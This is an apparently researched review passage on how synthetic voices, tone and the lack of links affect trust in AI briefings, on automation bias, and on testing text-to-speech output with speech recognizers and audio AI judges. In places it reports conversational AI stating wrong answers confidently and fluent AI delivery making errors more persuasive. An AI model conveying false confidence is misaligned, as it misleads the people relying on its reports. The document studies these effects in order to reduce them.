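Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019) changed the voice directly in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*. In their first experiment, with 394 people, they used a fast or slow voice with falling or rising pitch. They also varied how much listeners thought about the message, which psychologists call elaboration.

The thesis *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion* describes an experiment of the same design. As predicted, speed and intonation changed how confident the speaker seemed. How that confidence affected attitudes depended on elaboration, or how much listeners thought about the message. It served as a shortcut that changed attitudes directly among listeners who thought little, while among those who thought hard, it changed attitudes by making their thoughts about the message more favorable. A second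 experiment, which varied pitch, showed the same two processes.

Suppose a manager hears that supplier B delivers in five days. A distracted manager might accept the claim because the voice sounds sure. An attentive manager would think about it, but a confident voice could direct those thoughts toward the benefits of holding less stock, while a doubtful voice could lead the manager to ask where the figure came from. If the result carries over to briefings, telling managers to concentrate won't remove the influence of tone. Asking them to write down one reason the claim might be wrong could help more because it directs their thoughts, but these experiments didn't test that.

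Between these extremes, the effect is less dependable. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) found that when listeners gave the message a moderate amount of thought, falling intonation helped persuasion only in certain circumstances. *Vocal speed and processing of persuasive messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of speed on how people process a message follows a curve, so results for moderately fast speech may not hold for very fast speech.

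### Borrowing intelligence from a voice

A voice can also affect how capable the source of a message seems. In the first experiment of *The Sound of Intellect*, 162 museum visitors played the part of employers and judged job pitches by 18 business students. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated the candidates' intellect at 0.91 on average when they heard the pitch and −0.70 when they read the transcript. They were also more willing to hire the candidates they had heard (4.34 out of 10, compared with 3.06). Adding video to the sound made no measurable difference, so the advantage came from the voice. The candidates hadn't expected to do better when heard.

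A later experiment in the same paper is the most relevant to AI briefings. Trained actors read aloud pitches that the candidates had written, and the candidates again seemed more intelligent than when evaluators read the text, even though an actor's voice contains no information about the writer's intelligence. A synthetic voice reading an agent's report might also make the agent seem more intelligent, although the actors were human and an agent is not a job candidate.

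Liveliness seems to be part of the reason. In related experiments by the same researchers, people judged a speaker less thoughtful when an actor read the words in a monotone. Goupil and colleagues, by contrast, found that words with more variable pitch sounded less certain. The two results are compatible, because natural variation over a whole speech sounds like someone thinking, while random changes within a single invented word may sound like a loss of control. A company can therefore make a source seem more thoughtful by choosing an expressive voice, even if no more thought went into the words.

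### Whether synthetic voices vary with the evidence

Current text-to-speech software can vary the features that signal certainty. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, used written prompts to control speed, pitch variation and loudness separately. But commercial voices may not adjust these features to the strength of a claim, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether they sound more certain when stating well-supported findings than weak ones.

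Many AI voices probably don't reflect how certain the agent is. When a separate program reads a finished script, it usually receives only the words and perhaps some style instructions. It will read "Supplier B is about ten percent cheaper" the same way whether the agent had three quotes or fifty, unless the script or instructions indicate the difference. A model that produces speech directly may have more information about the agent's certainty, but only if the agent passes that information on.

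Ordinary speech also tends to sound certain. Goupil and colleagues note that people tend to start a sentence higher and louder and end it lower and quieter, partly because they run out of breath. This resembles the pattern that listeners hear as certainty. A synthetic voice trained on ordinary reading will probably reproduce it, so the voice may sound sure even if nobody designed it to persuade. This is an inference from how people speak and may not hold for a particular product.

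*Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), a study of people's reactions to errors by Amazon's Alexa, found that Alexa delivered its answers very definitively, which seemed to make people slower to notice when an answer was wrong. The researchers based this on watching the interactions and didn't compare Alexa with a more hesitant voice.

A person's tone is not a very accurate guide to their confidence either. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, no single vocal feature correlated above 0.25 with witnesses' confidence in their own statements, so each explained at most about 6% of the variation. This may understate the link, because witnesses were at least 80% confident in three quarters of the statements. Still, a listener who judges colleagues' confidence by their voices is relying on a weak signal, and a synthetic voice may carry no signal at all.

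### When the words hedge and the voice doesn't

Kirkland and colleagues' experiment gives some indication of what happens when words and tone conflict. Every sentence began with "I think", so the wording was equally tentative throughout, apart from the "uh", but fast, low-pitched versions sounded considerably more confident than slow, high-pitched ones. Tone can therefore change how strong a hedge seems. However, listeners rated how confident the speaker sounded and were not asked whether they believed the sentences.

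Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, measured decisions instead. They analyzed responses from 218 people in the United States, each of whom decided on 12 imaginary evenings whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least one in three:

1,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 33%

One group used a standard graph of the temperature forecast. The others saw the graph without its temperature scale and got the forecast in words, either as text or from one of six synthetic voices. The written and spoken forecasts contained many hedges, such as "might be around" and "could potentially". The researchers tried to make the voices sound uncertain too by slowing the hedges to 65% of normal speed and numbers to 70%, lowering the pitch of both by 5%, and adding pauses.

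Listeners made fewer sensible decisions than expected, while readers made more. Listeners more often skipped the salt when frost was likely and used it when frost was unlikely. Yet they were more confident in their decisions than readers were (85.5% compared with 82.4%, p = .031), which suggests their confidence was less well calibrated. Ratings of trust in the forecast didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

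The evidence on decisions is weaker than its p-value of .003 suggests. The test treats decisions as independent, but each person made 12, and someone who misunderstood the task may have repeated the same mistake. Memory could also explain the result, because listeners had to remember several temperatures and most played the recording only once.

The experiment also can't show whether the special delivery helped, because no group heard the same forecasts in an ordinary voice. Listeners might have done even worse without the special delivery. But people slow down to stress important words as well as to express doubt, and the researchers slowed the numbers almost as much as the hedges, so a listener could have heard "between 28 and 35" as emphatic rather than uncertain.

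Neither experiment shows how much listeners believe a hedged claim from a confident synthetic voice. A reasonable guess is that the confident tone weakens the hedge, which would raise belief. But according to *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025), listeners expect a voice to fit the words, so a mismatch could also make some of them suspicious and lower their belief.

### The case for a voice that expresses doubt

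Tone could also inform listeners, because a voice can place doubt on a single word and vary it by degrees. This takes almost no time. Restoring all the qualifications to the claim about supplier B adds about eight seconds, while an "uh" before "ten percent" takes less than one. Goupil and colleagues also found that, in a memory test, people recognized invented words slightly better when they had heard them in a doubtful tone, even though nobody had told them to pay attention to tone. If this holds for real sentences, a doubtful delivery could help a manager remember which figure was uncertain.

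Listeners seem to recognize when a machine sounds uncertain. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes a 2013 experiment in which people perceived a question-answering system's answers as less certain when it spoke with delays and fillers. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that developers could use fillers to make large changes in how certain a system sounds, and pitch and speed to make finer ones. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* proposes linking a system's delivery to its confidence in its answer.

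None of these experiments tied the voice to measured confidence, so they did not test whether doing so would improve decisions. The question-answering system's hesitations were built into the experiment, and Stokes and colleagues slowed particular words by a fixed rule, regardless of the odds of frost.

It would depend on how good the measurement is. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 claims, 80 of them correct, and the voice hesitates on 25 of the 100. The table shows three ways those hesitations could be split between correct and incorrect claims.

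| Agent's confidence | Hesitates on errors | Hesitates on correct claims | Correct when the voice sounds sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 12 of 20 | 13 of 80 | 67 of 75 (89%) |
| Uninformative | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Misleading | 2 of 20 | 23 of 80 | 57 of 75 (76%) |

A manager who checks only the hesitant claims finds 12 of the 20 errors in the first case, 5 in the second and 2 in the third. Checking 25 claims at random would find 5 on average, so the voice is useless in the second case and harmful in the third. The third case could arise if the agent confidently misreads a set of quotes but hesitates over sound claims because the documents disagree on minor points.

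Listeners who have learned that an AI voice's "uh" signals doubt may take its fluent sentences as a sign of confidence. That is useful when the confidence is accurate, but it could make confident mistakes more convincing than they would be in a voice that always sounds the same.

The same survey of fillers cites research in which conversational AI expressed confidence even when its answer was factually wrong. *MetaFaith* (2025) offers prompts meant to make a model's wording match its confidence. One allows fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only when they match the model's "actual confidence level". A synthetic voice reading a script written this way could convey the model's uncertainty. But if the model has high confidence in a false claim, it can follow the prompt perfectly and still state the claim confidently.

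The Washington Post's AI hosts said "um" and "uh" for effect, and listeners who hear many voices like that may learn to ignore hesitation even when it signals real uncertainty. Hesitation also doesn't give a reason for the uncertainty. "Uh, ten percent" may warn a manager, but "ten percent, on three of five quotes" also shows what to ask for next. Tone therefore works better alongside a spoken qualification than in place of one.

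Developers who want to check the tone of many briefings may use an AI judge, but it may not rely on the same cues as people. In Li and colleagues' experiment on sarcasm, people relied mainly on loudness to detect it, while an AI model that could process audio gave more weight to speed. If people and AI models also use different cues to detect doubt, the judge could rate a voice as appropriately cautious when the manager hears it as completely sure.

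### An expressive voice that made no difference

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a more human delivery of AI health advice changes decisions. The experiment gave 81 people eight descriptions of symptoms each. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and chose again. Half the recommendations came in an expressive voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one.

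Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it. The voice had no significant effect on how often they did so, how confident they were or how long they took. The researchers conclude that developers should pay more attention to the content of a system's recommendations than to how human it sounds.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on choices. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant switched in about 45% of contradicted cases with the expressive voice and 42% with the flat one. With only 162 such cases for each voice, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points like the one Van Zant and Berger found with 1,313 people.

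The experiment also didn't compare a confident voice with a doubtful one. Participants found the expressive voice warmer and more trustworthy, which could make its advice more persuasive, but its hesitations could make it sound less sure, and these effects may have canceled out. The researchers also set both voices to the same loudness, which removed one possible cue to confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about human-like voices in general than about a confident tone.

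### Sound quality and several voices

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even though the options were the same. They also cite a survey of voice research, which found that people generally liked human-like voices more and often found them more credible, but that the evidence on persuasion was inconsistent.

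The quality of a synthetic voice can affect listeners even when they don't know it is synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners' evaluations closely followed how realistic the audio was, but they identified synthetic speech less accurately than chance and were overconfident. Accent may matter too. In an exploratory part of their study, Stokes and colleagues found lower trust in forecasts from synthetic voices with Indian and Kenyan accents, although accent doesn't affect whether a forecast is right.

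Using several AI voices may also make a claim seem better supported than it is. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe earlier findings that people gain confidence from agreement even when the opinions are redundant and the consensus is spurious. Two AI hosts discussing the same report can produce this kind of agreement. If one says that supplier B is cheaper and the other replies, "Exactly, by about ten percent," the manager hears two voices agree, but both rely on the same three quotes. The findings didn't come from AI podcasts, so the idea that a second host would make the manager more confident is an inference. A company can avoid the risk by using a single voice or by having the second host ask what the estimate is based on.

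## Automation bias and the cues that prompt checking

A manager can check a briefing before signing, however convincing it sounds. Researchers have studied this kind of checking since the 1990s in experiments on automation bias, mostly with aids that people read on a screen.

### Two kinds of error in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both errors of automation bias, which are following an automated aid's wrong prompt and missing a problem that the aid does not report. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned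 this group that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

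These students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
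| Aid stayed silent (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid was wrong (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka doesn't report the "about 6", but the other figures imply it. The aid added 0.127 correct responses per event when it worked and cost an average of 0.515 when it failed. If f is the share of events on which it fails, half by silence and half by a wrong instruction, it stops helping when:

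(1 − f) × 0.127 = f × 0.515, which gives f ≈ 0.20

The aid failed on 12% of events, so it was still worth having. That conclusion assumes that every error is equally harmful and that people would rely just as much on a worse aid. In a supplier decision, one wrong recommendation could cost more than many correct ones save.

Skitka also tested remedies on 144 other students. Adding a second crew member, telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, and adding the word "Verify" to every prompt each made no significant difference. People who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they did not miss fewer events. Ending a briefing with "please check the full report" resembles the "Verify" prompt, so it may not achieve much.

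Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, yet they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking managers whether they check their briefings may therefore reveal little about whether they actually do.

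### Whether expertise protects

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen subset, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses on the screen. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

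When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. Not all of these matches were automation bias, because a difficult case can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way. To measure this, the researchers ran the assistant hidden from the doctors in the other consultations, where doctors arrived at its wrong suggestion on their own 38.8% of the time.

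The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm, but it was not statistically significant (p = .09). With only 13 doctors, the study can't show that expertise protected them either. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A manager who has heard two weeks of accurate briefings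 is in a similar position to these radiologists after the first ten mammograms.

Losses this large are unusual. A pooled analysis of clinical decision aids, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong advice made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. If doctors alone would misjudge 20 cases in 100, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

Some studies also suggest that people are more careful when the task is part of their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies that tested experts this way did find a bias, but a much weaker one. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to do tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether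 a criminal would reoffend.

Relying too little on AI advice can be a bigger problem than relying on it too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Managers also have a stake in their decisions, but the students had accurate gauges in front of them, and the radiologists had the mammogram. A manager listening in a car has only the agent's account, so their expertise is less useful.

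### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested which features of a written answer affect reliance. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web.

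The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore between the figures within each column. Compared with bare answers, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

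This doesn't mean that a briefing should leave out explanations. Adding one to an answer with sources made people 6.5 percentage points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. If q is the chance that the AI is right, the explanation breaks even when:

q × 6.5 = (1 − q) × 8.7, which gives q ≈ 0.57

By this rough estimate, explanations improve decisions overall if the AI is right more than 57% of the time, though they still make its errors more convincing.

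When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, 71.4% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 12.7% when it gave both. "Supplier B is about ten percent cheaper" also lacks an explanation and sources, so it could prompt a manager to ask for the evidence. But people who choose a short briefing may expect such answers and see nothing odd in them.

Contradictions made people a little more careful, but most still accepted the wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions arose by chance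 in three particular questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

### Hedges and reminders to check

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." does not always prompt people to check an AI's answer. Kim and another team tested hedges in 2024, in AI answers to medical questions. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report in *The Decision to Verify* that participants were free to search the web, but uncertainty did not lead them to look for more information. People with the AI checked less and got fewer questions right than people without it. Summarizing research on the subject in 2025, Kim and colleagues concluded that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately and others don't.

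Records of real conversations also show only a weak link between hedges and checking. Biswas and Lin compared users' replies to AI answers with and without features such as uncertain wording. When the wording was uncertain, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was 10% higher (for example, 11 to 70 instead of 10 to 70). The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who accepted it was only 4% higher.

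Answers that suggested checking had ratios 23% to 24% higher, and answers with a written web address had ratios 73% to 86% higher in one version of the analysis. These figures don't show that the features caused the questions. For example, a disputed subject may make an AI more likely to include a link and users more likely to question the answer.

Users concentrated their questions in certain conversations. In the most scrutinized 10% of longer conversations, they questioned at least 70% of the answers they could have checked. Such conversations were more common for technical help (14.0%) and factual questions (12.4%) than for writing (5.2%). A programmer may object because the code has just failed to run. A wrong briefing is less likely to provoke an immediate objection, because a manager may not discover that the warranty terms are poor until a part breaks a year later.

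General warnings seem to do little. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about an AI's limitations did not change users' trust. The "Verify" prompts in the flight simulator also failed. A manager who is told "I couldn't open the warranty file" at least knows what to check, unlike one who is told "This briefing may contain errors".

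### Checking when a web search is one click away

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a button that opened a Google search. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Checking was mainly a personal habit. Of the participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit these sites. People did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones (p = .92).

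More web checking did not predict more correct answers, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. For example, many pages suggest that Estonia recognized internet access as a human right in 2000, but the researchers judged that France was first, in 2009. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But individuals did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

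A friendly chatbot style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", made people more likely to accept errors. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 53% chance of choosing the friendly chatbot's wrong answer, compared with 35% for the neutral one (p = .03). The style had no significant effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right. Some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer presumably picked another wrong option. A cheerful opening might have a similar effect when read aloud.

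These participants may also have checked more than people normally do. They knew the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install it.

People checked less in the health experiment by Degachi and colleagues. Fifty-seven participants read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health in which one of three answers contained an error. Each answer had two links to pages with accurate information, but 38 participants opened none. One said the point of a chatbot was "to get information in one place". Another did not open the links but was satisfied because the chatbot had provided them.

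Questioning the AI is easier than opening a source, but it may not help. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it why its answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes users who hesitated over an AI's answer and asked follow-up questions, but adopted it anyway. A manager who asks a live voice agent "Are you sure?" may likewise become more confident without seeing any new evidence.

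### What happens to these cues in speech

Some cues readers can use are absent from audio or hard to notice by ear. The right-hand column below is inferred from the experiments with text and from what is known about listening, not from an experiment that removed these cues from a spoken briefing.

| Cue in a written report | What the listener gets | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a source | At most, the name of the source | Fewer people check |
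| Quotation marks | The same words without a boundary | More people take a supplier's claim for the agent's finding |
| Table | A series of sentences | Fewer people compare figures or notice a gap |
| Contradiction between paragraphs | Two statements some time apart | Fewer people notice it |
| Explanation | Often a shorter one | Less reliance on right and wrong answers alike |
| Hedge | The same hedge, if the script keeps it | Little change in checking |

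Losing links can also have a benefit. In the Theta experiment, sources made people more confident in their answers even when Theta was wrong, and some participants said sources made an answer seem more credible. Audio that never mentions sources would avoid this false reassurance, but audio that includes a phrase like "according to the supplier's quotes" might not.

Tables matter because they can make an omission visible. In this invented comparison, the agent found no warranty terms for supplier B:

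| | Current supplier | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Warranty | Two years | |

A reader can see the empty cell. A script made from this table might become "B charges 45,000, compared with 50,000 now, and your current supplier gives a two-year warranty." This is accurate, but the listener has to notice that B's warranty is missing. The script can state the gap directly with "I found no warranty terms for B."

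Contradictions are harder to make noticeable in speech. To catch the error about Brazil, a listener would have to remember the two-thirds claim and two population figures, then divide one figure by the other while the voice continued. Even in single questions, listeners miss more flaws than readers do.

### If few readers open sources anyway

One objection is that a spoken briefing can't reduce checking much if readers rarely check. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only about 1% of visits to ordinary websites were to links the chatbot supplied, because people who wanted to check mostly went elsewhere.

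The Theta experiment gives an idea of how much is at stake. When Theta was wrong, people got 19.5% of the questions right without sources. With sources, they got 37.0% right in the quarter of cases where they opened one and 24.2% right in the rest. The average gain from providing sources was therefore:

0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5) + 0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

A little over half of this gain came from cases in which people opened a source, although those people may have been more careful to begin with. So the objection is largely right for the average user. Without the links, people would make about eight more mistakes per 100 wrong answers, added to the more than 70 they already make with them.

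But the loss would not be spread evenly. It would fall mainly on the people who do check, such as the 45 who opened a source every time Theta gave them any. They may also protect their colleagues. If five people read the same report, and each has the 26% chance of opening a source that Kim and colleagues observed, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.78, or 78%

If all five hear the briefing as an audio file without links, that chance falls sharply. Opening a source doesn't guarantee that people will catch an error, since those who did so in the Theta experiment still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

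A company can send the links along with the audio, but the listener then has to stop and look at a screen, and even a little extra effort can discourage people from checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took more work.

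## How to test a spoken briefing

A company that adds links or a transcript to a spoken briefing as a safeguard has to test managers to find out whether the addition changes what they do. It should first check that the recording matches the script. Otherwise, if a manager signs with the wrong supplier, the company can't tell whether the manager trusted the briefing too much or heard the wrong name.

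### Comparing the recording with the script

The usual check is a round trip. Text-to-speech software turns the script into audio, a speech recognizer turns the audio back into text, and a program lines up the two texts and counts the differences:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) ÷ words in the script

The program has to write numbers the same way in both texts before it compares them. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes false alarms in which the voice read a number correctly but the recognizer wrote it in digits. It also reports real failures, including a Vietnamese voice that lost key figures, and confusions between "Starlink" and "Stalin".

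The word error rate treats all words alike. The 28-word version of the supplier briefing reads, "Supplier B is probably 8 to 12 percent cheaper, going by three of five quotes. The other two are out of date, and the warranty file wouldn't open." A recording that leaves out "The" and "and" would get the same score as one that leaves out "probably" and turns "wouldn't" into "would", although only the second changes the meaning.

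| Check | Without "The" and "and" | Without "probably", and with "would" |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Wrong names | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Wrong figures | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong negations | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Missing hedge words | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The recordings have the same error rate, but the manager hears that the agent could read the warranty only in the one with "would." In a 150-word briefing, that one word would add less than a percentage point to the error rate.

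A checker can score names, figures, negations and hedges separately by listing each one in the script and looking for it in the transcript. *Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (2026) uses this approach on 1,531 sentences with one target expression each. A sentence passes only if the transcript contains an accepted form of that expression. A sensible rule for a briefing is to re-record it after any wrong figure or missing negation, whatever the average score.

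### Evidence that the average misleads

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in software that transcribes patients' speech. In *WER is Unaware*, two clinicians compared 298 patient remarks with faulty transcripts and judged whether each error changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The word error rate tracked their judgments poorly, and so did measures designed to capture meaning. For example, changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" reverses the meaning but barely affects the word error rate.

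An AI judge that read both texts did much better. It matched the clinicians' agreed labels in 90% of cases, although the test set had only 50 examples.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added steady background noise to 272 practice consultations. The mildest noise raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but it doubled the share of the resulting medical notes that an AI judge rated unsafe, from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one of the paper's examples of a small but serious error, a patient could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but the transcript said "three or four steps".

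These errors arose when software listened to people. In *SP-MCQA*, Tee, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well people understand software, which matters more for briefings. Forty people listened to news passages of roughly 30 seconds to two minutes and answered multiple-choice questions about names, dates, figures and other key facts.

| Voice | Word error rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
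| FishSpeech | 5.7% | 81.2% |
| MaskGCT | 7.4% | 89.3% |
| Human recordings | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 9.0% | 90.4% |
| F5-TTS | 11.3% | 87.1% |

FishSpeech had the lowest word error rate, lower even than the human recordings, but its listeners got the most facts wrong. It sometimes dropped words mid-sentence, and one listener heard "2" where the text had 2,000. The four systems date from 2024, so newer voices may make fewer such errors, but a company that compares voices by word error rate could still pick the wrong one.

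Other measures help only partly. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, recommend counting wrong characters instead of wrong words, because this comes close to how people judge transcript quality. But changing "wouldn't" to "would" affects only about 2% of the characters in the supplier briefing. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring the share of sentences whose meaning an AI judges to have changed. That would catch the lost negation but might miss the lost "probably", because the AI judge focuses on the main intent and on details such as names.

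### When the recognizer makes the mistake

A mismatch may be the speech recognizer's error rather than the voice's. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran a recognizer on human recordings of the same sentences they gave to synthetic voices. In one collection, it missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. In another, it missed 66.7% of the very rare words. Supplier names are often rare words, so a briefing that includes them could produce many false alarms.

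Checking with two more speech recognizers eliminated most of the apparent errors. On very rare words that at least one recognizer could make out in the human recording, the two synthetic voices' apparent error rates fell from 10% to 3% and from 13% to 5%. Some of the remaining errors were only spelling variants, such as "Bessy" and "Bessie". The researchers had not yet checked the results with human listeners.

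Words that the recognizer can't handle in human speech are worth testing, because the synthetic voices got them wrong far more often than other words (4% to 6%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3%).

A recognizer can also hide an error by writing what the speaker should have said. If a voice reads "8-12%" as "eight minus twelve percent", the recognizer could still write "8-12%" if a range fits the context better. In *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, Luo and Wan (2026) examined 110 high-risk items in Chinese news, such as sports scores and aircraft models. The voice misread 55 of them, and the round-trip check caught only nine of those errors. The researchers chose difficult items, so the check would probably miss a smaller share of errors in ordinary text.

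The choice of speech recognizer also affects how many errors a test catches. Across 97 recordings from two voices with hidden errors, one recognizer transcribed the intended text instead of the error in 40, and another did so in only two. A transcript that matches the script is therefore weak evidence that the voice read a difficult number correctly.

For an important decision, someone can listen to the recording while reading the script. Automatic checks are more useful to a company that produces thousands of briefings. It could run several speech recognizers and have people listen to the items on which the recognizers disagree, plus a random sample of the figures on which they agree.

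### AI judges that listen

Some AI models can judge the audio directly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on tasks such as rebooking a flight. Its audio judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each spoken turn with the intended text and marked it right or wrong, checking names, amounts and codes especially closely.

To validate the judge, two linguists listened to recordings from 63 conversations. The judge agreed with the linguists at a Cohen's kappa of 0.777 (the maximum is 1), and the linguists agreed with each other at 0.754, so the judge did about as well as another linguist would have. Most of the errors the judge found were in combinations of letters and numbers. Listeners can't tell from context that a confirmation code is wrong, and they might likewise not notice if "Supplier B" became "Supplier D".

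This check covers only words, so a recording can pass even if the voice rushes through "probably". In *AudioJudge*, Manakul and Gan (2025) tried separate AI judges for words, sound quality and manner of speaking. Together, the judges ranked speech systems much as people did, with a correlation of up to 0.91. But ranking whole systems is easier than deciding whether a single hedge sounds uncertain.

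When an audio language model judges speech, high agreement with people doesn't prove that it used the sound. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* that a judge may rely on labels or reference material supplied with the recording. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports tests that changed the prosody but kept the words the same. The judges could respond to the change, but the direction of the effect differed between models and measures.

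Researchers have built tests for parts of this problem. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) tests AI judges on pairs of recordings that differ in manner of speaking. EmphAssess, a 2024 benchmark that it cites, tests whether a speech-to-speech model preserves the emphasis in the original speech.

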